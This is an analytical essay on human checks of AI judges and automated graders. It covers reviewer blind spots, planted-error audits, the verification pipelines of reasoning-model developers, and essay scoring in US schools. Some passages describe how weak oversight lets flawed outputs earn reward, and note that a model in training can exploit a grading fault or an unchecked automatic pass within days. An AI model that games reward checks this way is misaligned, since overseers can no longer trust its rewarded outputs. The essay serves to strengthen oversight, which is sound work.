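As an AI judge improves, its human reviewers can miss a larger share of its remaining errors, because people are worse at spotting errors when they are rare. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect. Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026), in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, reanalysed an experiment in which students sorted images of white blood cells into cancerous and non-cancerous. When 10 percent of the images showed cancerous cells, students missed 51.1 percent of those images. A majority vote of seven students missed even more, because each student was more likely than not to be wrong about a cancerous cell.

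*Automated face recognition assists with low‐prevalence face identity mismatches* cites a similar result for comparing faces. People missed nearly 50 percent of mismatches when mismatches made up 10 percent of the trials, and 25 percent when they made up half. Professionals show the effect too, and people miss rare targets more often the longer they work. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) studied 60 people searching for rare or common targets and attributed most misses of rare targets to wandering attention.

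If the judge in the running example made a tenth as many false acceptances, a reviewer of accepted steps would meet a bad one about once in 200. That is close to the rate in cancer screening and airport baggage checks, where *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) puts the share of real targets well below 1 percent. *The message matters* cites an estimate that initial screening misses 20 to 40 percent of cancers, and names low prevalence as one cause. These are visual tasks, and following an argument line by line may hold attention better. Nobody appears to have measured how low prevalence affects people reviewing reasoning steps.

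A developer can make bad steps less rare in a review by mixing in steps that the judge rejected, without telling reviewers which are which. In the running example, 90 percent of rejected steps are bad, so 47.5 percent of an equal mix of accepted and rejected steps would be bad. Reviewers then have twice as many steps to grade, but the developer can also measure false rejections.

Epping and colleagues tested a related remedy with 290 people on a medical labelling platform. A third of the images had known answers, and people received feedback on those. The share of cancerous cells in the other images stayed at 20 percent. When the researchers increased the share in the feedback images from 20 to 50 percent, people missed fewer cancerous cells but raised more false alarms.

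Asking for probabilities also helped. With the feedback images left at 20 percent, pooled yes-or-no answers from nine people missed 28 percent of cancerous cells. Nine pooled probability estimates, corrected against the images with known answers, missed about 9 percent and gave false alarms on about 3 percent of normal cells.

### Planting known errors

A developer can measure the detection rate by planting errors. If reviewers catch 30 of 50 planted errors, the rate is probably between 46 and 72 percent. If they check 300 steps and find no errors, the upper limit on the share of bad steps would be between 1.4 and 2.2 percent.

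Planting can also improve detection. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, had 32 people search for a T or an O among similar letters. When the researchers planted extra targets and gave feedback on them, people found 75.6 percent of the real targets, up from 68.0 percent, with no significant change in false alarms. In another experiment, with 160 people, detection didn't improve for a kind of target that the researchers never planted. Eye tracking suggested a reason, since people looked first at letters resembling the targets they had seen most often but didn't inspect more letters.

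Planted arithmetic slips would therefore probably not help reviewers notice a missing case. Planted errors should resemble the ones the judge lets through, and can be drawn from false acceptances found in earlier audits. They should also include deletions. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and ran several AI reviewers on the papers. The best reviewer caught 71 errors, and all the reviewers together caught 93. The seven they all missed were omissions. Litvak doesn't know how closely the planted errors match those in real papers, and the same uncertainty applies to a detection rate for planted reasoning errors.

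Airports already use this method. Becker and colleagues describe systems that project fake weapons into X-ray images of luggage and notify screeners as soon as they spot one. Screeners whose monthly score falls below a set standard have to retrain.

Simply slowing reviewers down is less promising. Becker and colleagues list several remedies that failed in visual search, including forcing people to wait before answering and showing them which parts of an image they hadn't looked at. A minimum time per step may therefore make reviews longer without helping reviewers catch many more errors.

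### Second reviewers and workload

Two reviewers who each independently catch 60 percent of errors would together catch 84 percent, if an objection from either one counts. In practice, they are likely to share some blind spots. If a fifth of errors escape everyone and each reviewer catches 75 percent of the rest, the pair catches only 75 percent of all errors. Becker and colleagues found mixed evidence on double review, which reduced the low-prevalence effect in one experiment but not in another.

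Adding a second reviewer is a poor use of time when the goal is to put an upper limit on the judge's error rate, even if the two reviewers are independent. If each reviewer catches 60 percent of the judge's errors, establishing a 1 percent limit takes 500 steps checked by one reviewer with no errors found. With two reviewers per step, it takes 357 steps but 714 gradings. Double review is more useful where each label matters individually, as in a calibration set or an anchor set.

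A safe daily workload is hard to set from this evidence, but speed can be a warning sign. Annotators on *Hard2Verify* graded about six steps an hour before review. Someone who returns 60 verdicts an hour on similar proofs is probably not checking them. Planting errors throughout a session would show when a reviewer's detection rate drops and they need a break.

*Counting the Bandages* (2026) gives a way to decide when a full check is worth the time. In its example, checking a financial brief takes 27 minutes (nine look-ups of 3 minutes each), and a missed error wastes 10 hours. The check therefore saves time on average only if the chance of an error is above 4.5 percent, or 7.5 percent if the checker catches only 60 percent of errors. The paper tested an AI reviewer, but the same arithmetic applies to people. It applies to checks meant to fix individual items, not to random audits, which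 can be worthwhile at much lower error rates.

### Blind and informed audits

The over-reliance that appeared in the fact-checking study can also make an AI look more accurate than it is. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) reports a preregistered experiment with 410 annotators. Those who saw a model's suggested labels worked no faster but felt more confident, and they adopted many of the suggestions. Scoring the model against their labels instead of labels from unassisted people raised its F1 score by as much as 0.56 on some categories.

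Two dataset audits from November 2026 show why it matters how the reviewers worked when reading an agreement rate. *DOCKET* (Spangher, Peale and colleagues, 2026) used language models to label public comments on US regulations. One of the researchers then checked a sample by hand, seeing each label and deciding whether it was right, and accepted 97 of 102 (95 percent). *On the Reliability of CyberGym Evaluation* (Ding and Wu, 2026) used a language model to look for inconsistencies in a cybersecurity benchmark's materials. Two people independently reviewed each of 90 labeled cases without seeing the label or the model's report, and 88 of the labels held up (98 percent).

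A reviewer who clicked "right" every time without reading anything would have upheld all 102 labels in the *DOCKET* check. In the CyberGym audit, blind reviewers had to choose among five categories themselves, and always picking the most common one would have matched only 40 of the 90 labels. High agreement in the CyberGym audit is therefore evidence that the reviewers did the work, but readers have to trust that the *DOCKET* reviewer was diligent in upholding 97 labels.

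Spangher and colleagues state that their check was not blind. Their blind checks of other labels gave lower figures, with 87 percent agreement on 52 pairs of claims and 80 percent of labels confirmed in a check of whether agencies had adopted commenters' wording. Those were different tasks, so blinding may explain only part of the gap.

In the CyberGym check, the reviewers' initial agreement may have been lower than 88 of 90, because the researchers re-examined each case in which a reviewer disagreed with the label and made the final decision. The sample also left out the 107 tasks on which two runs of the model had disagreed. For the most common label, Ding and Wu found no errors in 40 checks, which still allows an error rate as high as 7.5 percent. They note that this limit doesn't account for reviewers' mistakes. If the reviewers caught only 60 percent of wrong labels, the limit would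 rise to about 12.5 percent.

Reviewers can judge blind first and still use the AI's help afterward. In *WhoSaidIt* (2026), annotators recorded their own labels before seeing the model's, which then helped them find some examples they had overlooked. A developer could collect step verdicts the same way, using reviewers' initial verdicts to measure the judge and their revised ones to correct it.

### When the judge is better than the reviewer

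As judges improve, letting human objections override them can do more harm than good. Suppose a judge accepts 10,000 steps, of which 100 are bad. Reviewers who catch 60 percent of the bad steps and wrongly reject 2 percent of the good ones would raise 60 justified objections and 198 mistaken ones. If their verdicts always prevailed, the number of errors would rise from 100 to 238. Objections to a strong judge should therefore lead to a closer look, as they did in the CyberGym audit, rather than an automatic reversal.

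There is good evidence that AI reviewers find errors that people miss. In *To Err Is Human* (2025), an AI checker flagged 316 possible mistakes in 60 published AI papers, and people confirmed 263 of them. The checker also caught 60 percent of a separate set of planted mistakes. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026), the best systems caught 71 percent of planted errors in astrophysics papers and 81 percent in machine-learning papers. People are also an unreliable standard for comparison on some tasks. In *LLMs as Span Annotators* (2025), researchers who didn't know who had made each annotation judged 49.5 percent of the AI's annotations correct, compared with 45.3 percent of the human ones.

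A human reviewer who is less accurate than an AI judge can still help by catching errors the judge misses. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) tested AI judges on pairs of clinical notes that differed by one planted error. Depending on their design, the judges gave the faulty note the lower score 79 to 94 percent of the time when the error was an addition or alteration, but only 50 to 63 percent of the time when it was an omission (chance is 50 percent). Physicians in earlier work caught omissions about as often as factual errors. Human reviewers may not keep this advantage, because the judges did better on omissions when they first listed the facts a note should contain and then checked for each.

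The more lasting argument for human review is about whose labels people endorse. *Humans Hallucinate Too* (2025) studied subjective labels and found that GPT-4 could distinguish reasonable human labels from unreasonable ones and suggest better alternatives. However, people did not prefer the model's own predictions to the original human labels, so the model was useful for catching slips but not as a substitute for human judgement.

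This argument matters little for a line of algebra, but it does matter for steps like the loan decision based on nationality. A judge's prediction of people's considered verdict might be more accurate than a tired reviewer's answer, but a developer can confirm that only by collecting some considered verdicts, which excludes quick approvals from people who haven't followed the reasoning. Once a judge is reliable on correctness, experts' limited time is better spent on a few slow, blind reviews of steps whose method is in question than on thousands of quick checks of algebra.

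## Human checks in systems trained to reason

Developers who describe how they train models to reason often report that people labelled some of the examples an AI judge learned from, but rarely that people checked the rewards the judge later gave. The published accounts therefore show more about how developers build a judge than about how it behaves when they use it to train a model.

### Quality control when people labelled the steps

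People graded the reasoning steps in PRM800K, OpenAI's 2023 set of 800,000 step labels, so the quality controls applied to the labellers. To make test problems, Lightman and colleagues marked in advance which steps of certain solutions a labeller could reasonably reject. Before the main phase, each labeller graded 30 test problems and had to agree with the researchers at least 75 percent of the time. In each of the main phase's ten rounds, the researchers mixed 10 to 20 more test problems into the normal work. They removed labellers whose quality dropped too far and wrote teaching material about common mistakes.

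In each round, the current step judge scored many solutions to every problem, and the researchers gave people the highest-scoring ones that ended in a wrong answer to label. The judge must have misjudged at least one step in each. The researchers then retrained it on all the labels collected so far. In a smaller experiment, they estimated that this kind of selection needed 2.6 times fewer labels than random selection, although their largest judge supplied those labels instead of people.

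This was an early form of escalation, triggered by a wrong final answer. That trigger seldom catches a solution that reaches the right answer through bad reasoning, and it can't work for proofs, which often have no final answer to check. OpenAI also didn't train the solution-writing model on the judge's scores, so the project couldn't show how reliable the judge would be when scoring a model trained to raise those scores.

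### How DeepSeek phased out expert labels

The Chinese developer DeepSeek trained a model on its judge's scores. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) describes a judge that scores whole proofs and writes a critique listing the faults it finds. The judge gives 1 to a complete and rigorous proof, 0.5 to a proof with minor errors or omissions, and 0 to a proof with a fatal error.

Mathematical experts first scored a random sample of AI-written proofs, and the judge learned to predict their scores. Its reward was 1 minus the difference between its score and the expert's. The judge could earn full reward by giving a flawed proof the right score, even if it invented the faults it cited. The experts therefore also rated the judge's critiques on whether the cited faults existed and justified the score. A second AI, the meta-verifier, learned to predict these ratings, and the researchers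 multiplied the judge's reward by the meta-verifier's rating.

The average rating of the critiques rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and the judge's scores stayed as accurate as before. But those ratings came from the meta-verifier, and the judge had been trained to get high ratings from it, so expert ratings would have been better evidence.

The judge then rewarded another model for writing proofs. As that model improved, its errors became subtler and experts needed more time to label its proofs for the judge's next round of training. The researchers began showing experts several AI critiques of each proof. They then noticed that the meta-verifier already checked critiques, so they automated that task.

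### One proof through the automated rule

The judge writes n critiques of a proof. For each critique that reports a fault, the meta-verifier produces m reviews, and the critique counts as valid if most of the reviews confirm it. If at least k of the critiques with the lowest score are valid, the proof gets that score as its label. If no critique is valid, its label is 1. In all other cases, the researchers discard the proof or send it to an expert.

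Suppose n is 4, m is 3 and k is 2, and a proof divides by a quantity that could be zero. One critique reports no problems and scores the proof 1. Another reports a missing detail and scores it 0.5. The last two report the possible division by zero and score it 0. The table shows four ways the reviews could turn out.

| Reviews confirming the 0.5 critique | Reviews confirming the first 0 critique | Reviews confirming the second 0 critique | Result |
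|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 | Label 0 |
| 1 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 1 of 3 | Discard or expert |
| 3 of 3 | 1 of 3 | 0 of 3 | Discard or expert |
| 1 of 3 | 1 of 3 | 0 of 3 | Label 1 |

In the last row, the judge finds a real fault twice, but the reviews dismiss it and the flawed proof gets full marks. It would also get full marks if all four critiques missed the fault, leaving nothing to review. No expert sees the proof in either case.

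More critiques of a proof raise the chance of finding a fault. But AI reviewers tend to share errors, and repeated critiques from one judge can all miss a fault it has never learned to detect. The flawed proof then enters the next round of training as an example of a perfect proof, which teaches the judge to accept the fault.

### What DeepSeek's account leaves out

In the last two rounds of training, the automated rule replaced human labelling entirely. Presumably the researchers then discarded every unresolved proof. Shao and colleagues write that quality checks confirmed the automated labels "aligned well with expert judgments". They don't report how many labels the experts checked, how often they agreed or whether they graded blind. They also give no values for n, m or k.

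If experts checked 20 labels at random and agreed with all of them, up to 14 percent of the labels could still be wrong. Agreement on 100 checks would lower that limit to 3 percent, but the checks would take 250 hours at the 2.5 hours per solution that careful olympiad grading took in *Hard2Verify*.

Discarding hard cases can also make the judge seem more accurate than it is. Suppose the rule labels 700 of 1,000 proofs and gets 97 percent of them right. If the judge would be right on only 60 percent of the 300 discarded proofs, its accuracy on all 1,000 would be 86 percent. The judge has to score both kinds of proof when it supplies rewards, but it isn't trained on the harder kind.

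Experts graded the finished system's best proofs for 24 competition problems and found that it fully solved 20. This is strong evidence that the training worked, but weaker evidence that the rewards were accurate, because the proofs came from a long search that kept whatever the AI judge scored highest.

### Later systems built on the same design

Other developers have since reused DeepSeek's judge or its design. *Achieving Gold-Medal-Level Olympiad Reasoning via Simple and Unified Scaling* (Li, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) used DeepSeekMath-V2 itself to reward the proofs of a smaller model, SU-01. Li, Zhan and colleagues warn that this kind of reward is more vulnerable to the judge's quirks than an answer check is, and they replaced malformed outputs before the judge saw them. Experts graded SU-01's final competition proofs, but the description of the reward includes no human check of the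 judge's scores during training.

In *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (2026), Moshkov, Ge and colleagues at NVIDIA largely followed DeepSeek's reward design. Their system officially entered the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), where human graders gave it 30 points out of 42. Its own AI judges and a separate jury of three other models had each estimated about 32. Both gave too much credit on the same two problems, which the researchers attribute to a shared blind spot. The gap was larger in *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026), which describes AI grades for olympiad proofs as "substantially more generous" than a human rating of 61.9.

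Moshkov and colleagues also tested their judges on 300 proofs. One proof passed all 24 judgments, eight from each of three models, but it relied on an invalid argument about rearranging columns, and a counterexample refuted its result. SU-01 made the same kind of mistake on an IMO problem, and experts gave that proof no points. The AI jury supplied the reference verdicts for the 300 proofs, so the test couldn't reveal errors that the jury also missed.

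*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes using the same network to write answers and grade them against rubrics on tasks without a simple automatic check. Reinforcement learning trains both abilities together. The developers report using "only a minimal set of diverse human annotations" but don't say how many. Because every update can change the judge as well as the model, an anchor set would be useful only if the judge regraded it throughout training.

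### An audit that rejected 12 of 30 batches

Yang, Wang and colleagues at Peking University give the most detailed account of a human audit in *ProofVerifier* (2026). To label proofs for training a judge, they had three AI models give five judgments on each proof and kept only the proofs on which all five agreed. They then audited the labels in batches, each with a single problem source, proof-writing model and prompting method.

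People checked the AI labels on each batch of proofs in up to three rounds. They had to agree with at least 75 percent of the labels in a sample of about 0.5 percent of the proofs, then 80 percent in a 1 percent sample, then 90 percent in a 2.5 percent sample. A batch that failed any round was rejected. Eighteen of the 30 batches passed, with average agreement of 94.3 percent.

According to the published counts for all 30 batches, people checked 657 labels on which all five AI judgments matched. They agreed with about 86 percent of them, so unanimous judgments were wrong about one time in seven. In the rejected batches, agreement was only 72 percent. Some bad labels still got into the accepted batches, where people rejected about 5 percent of the proofs that all five judgments had passed. The true error rates in these batches are probably a little higher, because the same checks decided which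 batches to keep.

The audit took under 100 hours. The researchers estimate that labelling the whole training set by hand would have taken at least 1,200 hours, although their rate of 50 hours per 1,000 proofs gives about 1,050. Dropping whole batches saved reviewers time because proofs made in the same way tended to have the same labelling problems.

### Human checks on individual steps

Wu, Kong and colleagues (2025) combined escalation with spot-checks in *OPV*, where they trained a judge to find the first wrong step in a solution. The judge examined each solution several times. If its answers varied too much, the researchers sent the solution to an expert. They also sent experts a small share of the consistent cases, in case the judge was confidently wrong. They retrained the judge after each round and collected over 40,000 expert annotations in all.

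Their description of this selection gives neither the size of that small share nor the judge's error rate on it. The error rate would have been especially useful because it would show how many errors escalation alone misses.

The experts graded summaries that another model had written, with dead ends and repetition removed. Summaries are quicker to check, but they can hide errors or add new ones. When the finished judge screened 674,000 existing solutions, it flagged 53,700. People checked 50 of those and upheld 44. In two of the other six, the summary had created the apparent error. With 50 checks, the true share of valid flags could be anywhere from 76 to 94 percent. The researchers report no such check of the 620,000 unflagged solutions, so the false acceptances among them remain unmeasured.

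Agreement was somewhat lower in smaller audits of step labels than in the proof audit. In *PRO-Step* (2026), a study of models that search for information before answering, researchers graded the steps of 50 solutions and agreed with the AI labeller 84 percent of the time across all step types. When they compared AI labellers with each other, agreement beyond chance was 0.82 for answers but only 0.12 for intermediate reasoning, on a scale where 1 is perfect. They attribute the low score to the criterion, which was whether a thought added useful new information. Reasoning steps made up only a tenth of that comparison, so the 0.12 is imprecise.

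For *Enhancing Bug-Exposing Test Generation via Step-Level Credit Assignment and Self-Distillation* (2026), researchers reviewed 450 step labels and corrected 46, about 10 percent. They may have agreed with more labels than they would have if they had graded the steps from scratch. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (2026) reports that a judge matched people less often on how an agent worked than on whether it succeeded.

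Some developers avoid human step labels altogether. In *LeanPRM*, Lafuente-Mercado, Rahman and colleagues (2026) had a model write each proof in both ordinary language and a formal version, then used the proof checker Lean to label 152,000 steps. Lean can check only the formal version, so a label is reliable only if the two versions match.

### What the reports disclose

In the table, "not disclosed" means that a report gives no figure where it describes its judge or the judge's training labels.

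| Report | What people did | Human checks | Agreement with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shao and colleagues | Scored proofs and critiques, then only checked quality | Not disclosed | "Aligned well", no figure |
| Wu and colleagues | Labelled inconsistent cases and a few consistent ones | Over 40,000 | 88% of 50 flags |
| Yang and colleagues | Audited batches of AI labels | About 860 proofs | 94.3% in accepted batches |
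| Li and colleagues | Graded final competition proofs | Not disclosed for the reward | Not disclosed |
| Moshkov and colleagues | Graded final competition proofs | Not disclosed for the reward | Not disclosed |
| *DeepSeek-V4* | Supplied a "minimal set" of annotations | Not disclosed | Not disclosed |
| *PRO-Step* | Audited AI step labels | 50 solutions | 84% |
| *Enhancing Bug-Exposing Test Generation via Step-Level Credit Assignment and Self-Distillation* | Corrected step labels | 450 steps | 90% |

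People may have checked the work even where a report gives no figure. Moshkov and colleagues thank five people for help with proof grading, but they describe human grading of only one late solution, apart from the official IMO results. These reports also come from groups that publish their training methods, so they may not be typical of the industry.

### Labels are easier to check than rewards

Most of the checks in the table concern labels that people can review before training starts. A judge that learned from good labels can still give bad rewards once the model begins to write new kinds of proof. *QED-Nano* (2026) describes a more direct check of the reward, in which researchers compared possible graders partly by testing them on 438 human-graded solutions to 22 problems. They ignored any leniency that applied equally to all solutions to a problem, since the training method compares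 attempts at the same problem. But this test also used solutions that existed before the training run.

Yang and colleagues report a human check of a judge used during training. While their proof judge was learning, a second AI read its written reasoning and cancelled the reward if the text was garbled or repetitive. In one stretch of training, the second AI flagged 0.6 to 2.0 percent of outputs. People inspected a sample, and the researchers report true positive and true negative rates of about 96 percent.

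The true negative rate probably means that 96 percent of unflagged outputs were sound. It can hardly mean that the AI left 96 percent of sound outputs unflagged, because wrongly flagging the other 4 percent would have produced more flags than it raised. If the first reading is right, about 4 percent of outputs were faulty and escaped the filter, at least twice as many as it caught. The researchers don't report how many outputs people inspected, so the 4 percent may be based on only a few cases.

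## Human checks on automated graders in everyday use

Netflix and several school systems use automated graders on hundreds of thousands of texts or more. They publish more about their routine human checks than most developers of reasoning models do. These graders don't score reasoning steps, but their records include errors that the human checks missed.

### A weekly sample at Netflix

Netflix tested a language model that judges short explanations of why the service recommends a title, such as a line comparing one holiday romance with another. According to *The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations*, another model wrote hundreds of thousands of explanations a week, and the judge passed or failed each one on three criteria. If an explanation failed, the writing model received the judge's reason and tried again, up to three times. The system dropped any explanation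 that still failed.

People rated about 300 explanations a week, at most about 0.15 percent of the total. The sample included explanations that passed at once, passed after revision or were dropped by the system, so it could reveal false rejections as well as false acceptances. It also favoured newer titles, where the researchers expected drift to appear first. At least three people rated each explanation, and their majority verdict served as the human standard. At one minute per rating, three ratings per explanation take about 15 hours a week.

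Explanations that pass after revision deserve separate attention because each retry gives the judge another chance to accept a bad one. If the judge accepts 10 percent of bad drafts at random, a writing model that produces only bad drafts has a 34 percent chance of getting one accepted in four attempts.

The researchers set no fixed target for the judge. They scored each rater against the majority verdict and required the judge's score to be at least

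(average of the raters' scores) − 2 × (standard deviation of the raters' scores).

They applied this rule to the share of bad explanations the judge rejected, the share of good ones it passed, and how often it rejected bad ones for the same reason people did. In a week with hard cases, the raters disagree more and the limit falls, so the judge isn't penalised for cases that people also find hard.

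One careless rater can lower the limit too. If three raters catch 92, 90 and 88 percent of bad explanations, the judge has to catch at least 86 percent. If the third rater catches only 70 percent, the limit drops to about 60 percent. A developer who copies this rule should add a fixed minimum.

The judge stayed within its limits in every weekly sample during the five-week trial, so nothing triggered retuning. These results rule out a large decline but not a small one. For example, if 30 of 300 explanations were bad and the judge caught 27, its true catch rate could be from 74 to 97 percent.

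Human readers still found faults that the agreement scores did not reveal. Some explanations compared stand-up specials that shared tags but came from very different cultural contexts. Others met every criterion but were still confusing or oddly framed. The raters and the judge followed the same guidelines, so flawed guidelines could lead both to the same wrong verdict. When a fault recurred, Netflix's writing experts revised the guidelines for both the raters and the judge. Reviewers of reasoning steps could catch similar gaps if they had somewhere to note, for example, that a step is correct but pointless.

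### How Texas divides answers between people and an engine

Since December 2023, an automated engine has scored most written answers on STAAR, the Texas school tests. The engine learns from human-scored answers to each question, and state officials distinguish it from generative AI such as ChatGPT. According to the Texas Education Agency's *Scoring Process for STAAR Constructed Responses* (2023), people score at least 25 percent of answers, and their scores replace the engine's.

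The Texas Education Agency's *Texas STAAR RLA Spring 2024 Administration* covers 9.7 million answers on reading and writing tests. People scored 28.2 percent of them, for the reasons shown in the table. The agreement rates are averages for the 16 short-answer questions.

| Reason for human scoring | Share of all answers | Engine matched final human score | Two people matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random selection | 9.6% | 87.1% | 84.8% |
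| Low engine confidence | 16.4% | 72.5% | 78.9% |
| Unusual answer | 2.3% | Not comparable | Not comparable |

The engine's confidence helped predict when people would disagree with its score. They gave a different score on about 28 percent of the low-confidence short answers, or nearly 300,000, compared with about 13 percent in the random sample. But people agreed with one another less often on the low-confidence answers, so some of those changes probably replaced one defensible score with another.

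The comparison in the random sample favours the engine, which looks more consistent than people. The agency compared the engine's scores with the final scores, after experts had settled some disagreements, but it compared people's scores with each other before those disagreements were settled.

One trigger for escalation was almost no use. The engine flagged about 65,000 answers for unfamiliar vocabulary, and experts gave 97 to 100 percent of them a zero, depending on the question. The agency is considering whether to stop sending these answers to people. A developer who drops such a trigger should keep the affected answers in the random sample in case they change.

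Some Texas essays had no chance of a human check. The engine automatically gave a zero to essays of eight words or fewer, essays copied mostly from the test, and a few other kinds, which together made up about 10 percent of the 3.2 million essays. The random sample appears to have left them out, because it covered 9.0 percent of essays instead of the planned 10, so the published agreement rates don't cover those zeros. In a training reward, automatically rejecting some steps is fairly safe because the model gains nothing by triggering the rule, but automatically accepting steps with no chance of a check would give the model something to exploit.

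The agency's rules for second readings imply that even this partial review took about 4.1 million human readings in spring 2024, which would take about 69,000 hours at one minute each. Menchaca (2026), in *STAAR rescoring requests from Texas schools triple in one year*, reports the agency's estimate that all-human scoring would need four to five times as many scorers and cost another $15 million to $20 million a year.

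### Checks on the human scorers

Texas also checks its human scorers. Educators agree on scores for a set of sample answers, and scorers have to pass a test based on that set before they can grade. In spring 2024, scorers didn't see the engine's score. A second person read every essay that went to human scoring and a quarter of the short answers. An expert settled any disagreement on a short answer and any gap of more than one point on either part of an essay. Supervisors also rescored a small share of answers.

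The engine has to meet limits common in US testing. On short answers, its rate of agreement with human scorers can be at most 5.25 percentage points below the rate at which they agree with each other. The agency takes this limit from PARCC, a consortium of states. Two other limits come from Williamson, Xi and Breyer (2012). The first uses weighted kappa, an agreement score that penalises large differences more than small ones, with 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance. The engine's kappa must be at least 0.7 on essays and, on short answers, at most 0.10 below the kappa between human scorers. The second requires the engine's average score to be within 0.15 standard deviations of the human average.

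All 24 questions met these limits in the random sample. The agency also checked seven groups of pupils separately. The only failures were on two-point short answers, where one of eight questions missed a limit for boys and one of eight for pupils still learning English.

Cambium Assessment, which supplied the engine, documented the engine's performance under the agency's direction. New Zealand's qualifications authority had an outside organisation, NZCER (2026), compare its automated scores with human marks from two rounds of tests.

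The Texas Education Agency receives monitoring reports every day during testing. The agency told The Austin Chronicle that it pauses scoring if an engine doesn't match human scorers well enough, then reprograms the engine and rescores every affected answer. David DeMatthews, a professor of educational leadership at the University of Texas, told the newspaper he worries that such monitoring will lapse over time as "people stop checking."

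### The 2025 Massachusetts error

Limits on average agreement can miss a serious fault that affects few essays. Before Massachusetts adopted its engine, it had the engine rescore close to 400,000 responses in a trial described in a report to the Massachusetts Board of Elementary and Secondary Education (2019). The Massachusetts Department of Elementary and Secondary Education's *Scoring Student Answers to Constructed-Response Questions and Essays* describes how people now reread 10 percent of essays in grades 3 to 8 and every essay in grade 10, and score any essay the engine can't.

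In 2025, the engine still gave wrong scores to about 1,400 of 750,000 essays (Boston.com, *More than 1,000 MCAS essays scored incorrectly due to AI mishap*, 2025). The state blamed a temporary "technical issue" and didn't describe it further. It said the error affected one or two pupils in each of 145 districts, but its totals imply about ten essays per district.

In mid-July, a teacher at an elementary school in Lowell noticed that pupils' scores didn't fit their essays. A district official reread three of the essays. One score was off by one point and another by two, and the third essay had received a zero when she thought it deserved six out of seven. The testing contractor, Cognia, then investigated and had the affected essays rescored.

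If people reread a random 10 percent of essays, they should have seen about 140 of the 1,400 faulty ones. The chance of missing them all is 0.9¹⁴⁰⁰, or about 1 in 10⁶⁴. So either people reread many faulty essays without recognising a pattern, or the rereading did not work as a random check of the final scores.

The first explanation is plausible because ordinary disagreements could have hidden the fault. In Texas, the engine's score for ideas differed from the final human score by more than one point on about 10 percent of essays. At that rate, 75,000 rereadings would produce about 7,500 such gaps, and chance alone could move that number by 160 in either direction. The fault would have added at most about 140 gaps. Even if every affected essay had lost six points, the state's average score would have fallen by only about 0.01 points.

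The second explanation is also possible. The fault may have changed scores after people had finished rereading, or it may have affected essays in batches. If it affected 14 batches of 100 essays and people reread whole batches, they would have had a 23 percent chance of missing all 14.

The Lowell official, Wendy Crocker-Roberge, suggested that rereading 10 percent might not be enough. But if the rereading was random, people had already seen plenty of wrongly scored essays, and it would be more useful to investigate every very large gap between the engine's score and a person's. Gaps such as a zero from the engine and a six from a person should be rare enough to make this practical. New Jersey once had a similar rule. According to Government Technology, from about 2016 one person and one engine scored every essay, and a second person read it if the scores were far apart. The state later moved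 away from having both score every essay.

A fault as common as the one in Massachusetts would affect about 336 of the 180,000 accepted steps in the running example. At an audit rate of 1 percent, human auditors would probably see three or four of them. If the auditors only added these to the count of disagreements, the developer would learn almost nothing, because the same audit would turn up about 90 other false acceptances. To find the fault, the auditors would have to notice that the three or four steps had something in common.

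### What appeals can and cannot find

The Lowell teacher had good reason to question a zero on a strong essay. A six on a weak essay would have been much less likely to prompt a complaint, so the errors found through appeals are mostly scores that are too low.

Texas schools can ask for a human rescore and pay a fee unless the score changes. Menchaca reports that requests on reading tests rose from 2,758 in spring 2024 to 21,620 in 2025 and 64,489 in 2026. In 2026, the state raised more than 13,300 scores, about one for every five requests. The Longview News-Journal's *Dallas ISD asked for rescore of thousands of STAAR tests* reports that scores rose on about a third of the tests one district submitted in 2025. Schools choose answers they think deserve more, so these figures don't estimate the engine's error rate. Scores changed on less than 0.5 percent of all open-ended reading responses,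 according to San Angelo LIVE!'s *STAAR Rescoring Requests Spike After Schools Question Computer Grading* (2026), a republication of Menchaca's article.

The engine had originally given 58 percent of the scores that were raised on appeal in 2026, and people had given 42 percent. If people still scored about 28 percent of answers, as in 2024, their scores were nearly twice as likely as the engine's to be raised. People weren't necessarily less accurate, since they received the answers that were hardest for the engine to score, but human scores can also be wrong.

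Texas also has checks that don't depend on complaints. Since December 2025, the Texas Education Agency has automatically rescored essays when a pupil is within one point of the next performance level. This rule escalates essays based on what is at stake, regardless of the scoring engine's confidence. A developer could similarly escalate a reasoning step when its verdict determines whether the whole solution earns a reward.

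Menchaca's *11 Texas districts, campuses to see A-F ratings increase* (2026) reports that a yearly expert review in 2026 led to extra credit for about 27,200 pupils on very short typed answers. The essay engine had graded none of these answers, so the corrections are not evidence against it. But the number of pupils helped by this planned review was about twice the number of scores raised on appeal.

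A model in training can't appeal a grade. Even if it could, appeals would catch few false acceptances, because a writer has no reason to report an undeserved pass.

### When the writer learns from the grader

Much of the routine used in school testing would work for reasoning steps. Developers can test human scorers before they start, hide the judge's verdict from them, have a second person read some of their work and send disagreements to an expert. The agreement rates between automated and human scores are harder to reproduce. In spring 2024, Texas reprogrammed its scoring engine with between 2,500 and 23,000 human-scored answers to each question. A step judge has to grade solutions to thousands of different problems, most of which no person has scored.

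New Hampshire Public Radio (2024) reported that the state usually sent 15 to 25 percent of student essays to human scorers. It returned to full human scoring when it introduced new writing prompts, because the automated scoring engine had not yet learned to score them.

An engine can also become less accurate when the writers change. The testing organisation ETS found that its e-rater engine scored AI-generated essays higher than human raters did. Those essays were strong on the language features that usually go with good writing, even when their arguments were limited, so polished language had become a less reliable sign of good thinking. A step judge trained on human solutions could similarly overrate a model's fluent reasoning.

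Pupils also adapt to automated scoring engines. An Austin English teacher told The Austin Chronicle that teachers sometimes use AI to score practice essays because a machine will grade the real ones. Her pupils adapt slowly, though, because they sit the test once a year and can't try thousands of versions of an essay to see which scores best.

Texas reprogrammed its automated scoring engine a few days after the spring 2024 tests closed, then rescored all the answers, so the delay did little harm. A model in training would have learned from the wrong scores in the meantime, and such a model can learn to exploit a grading fault within days.
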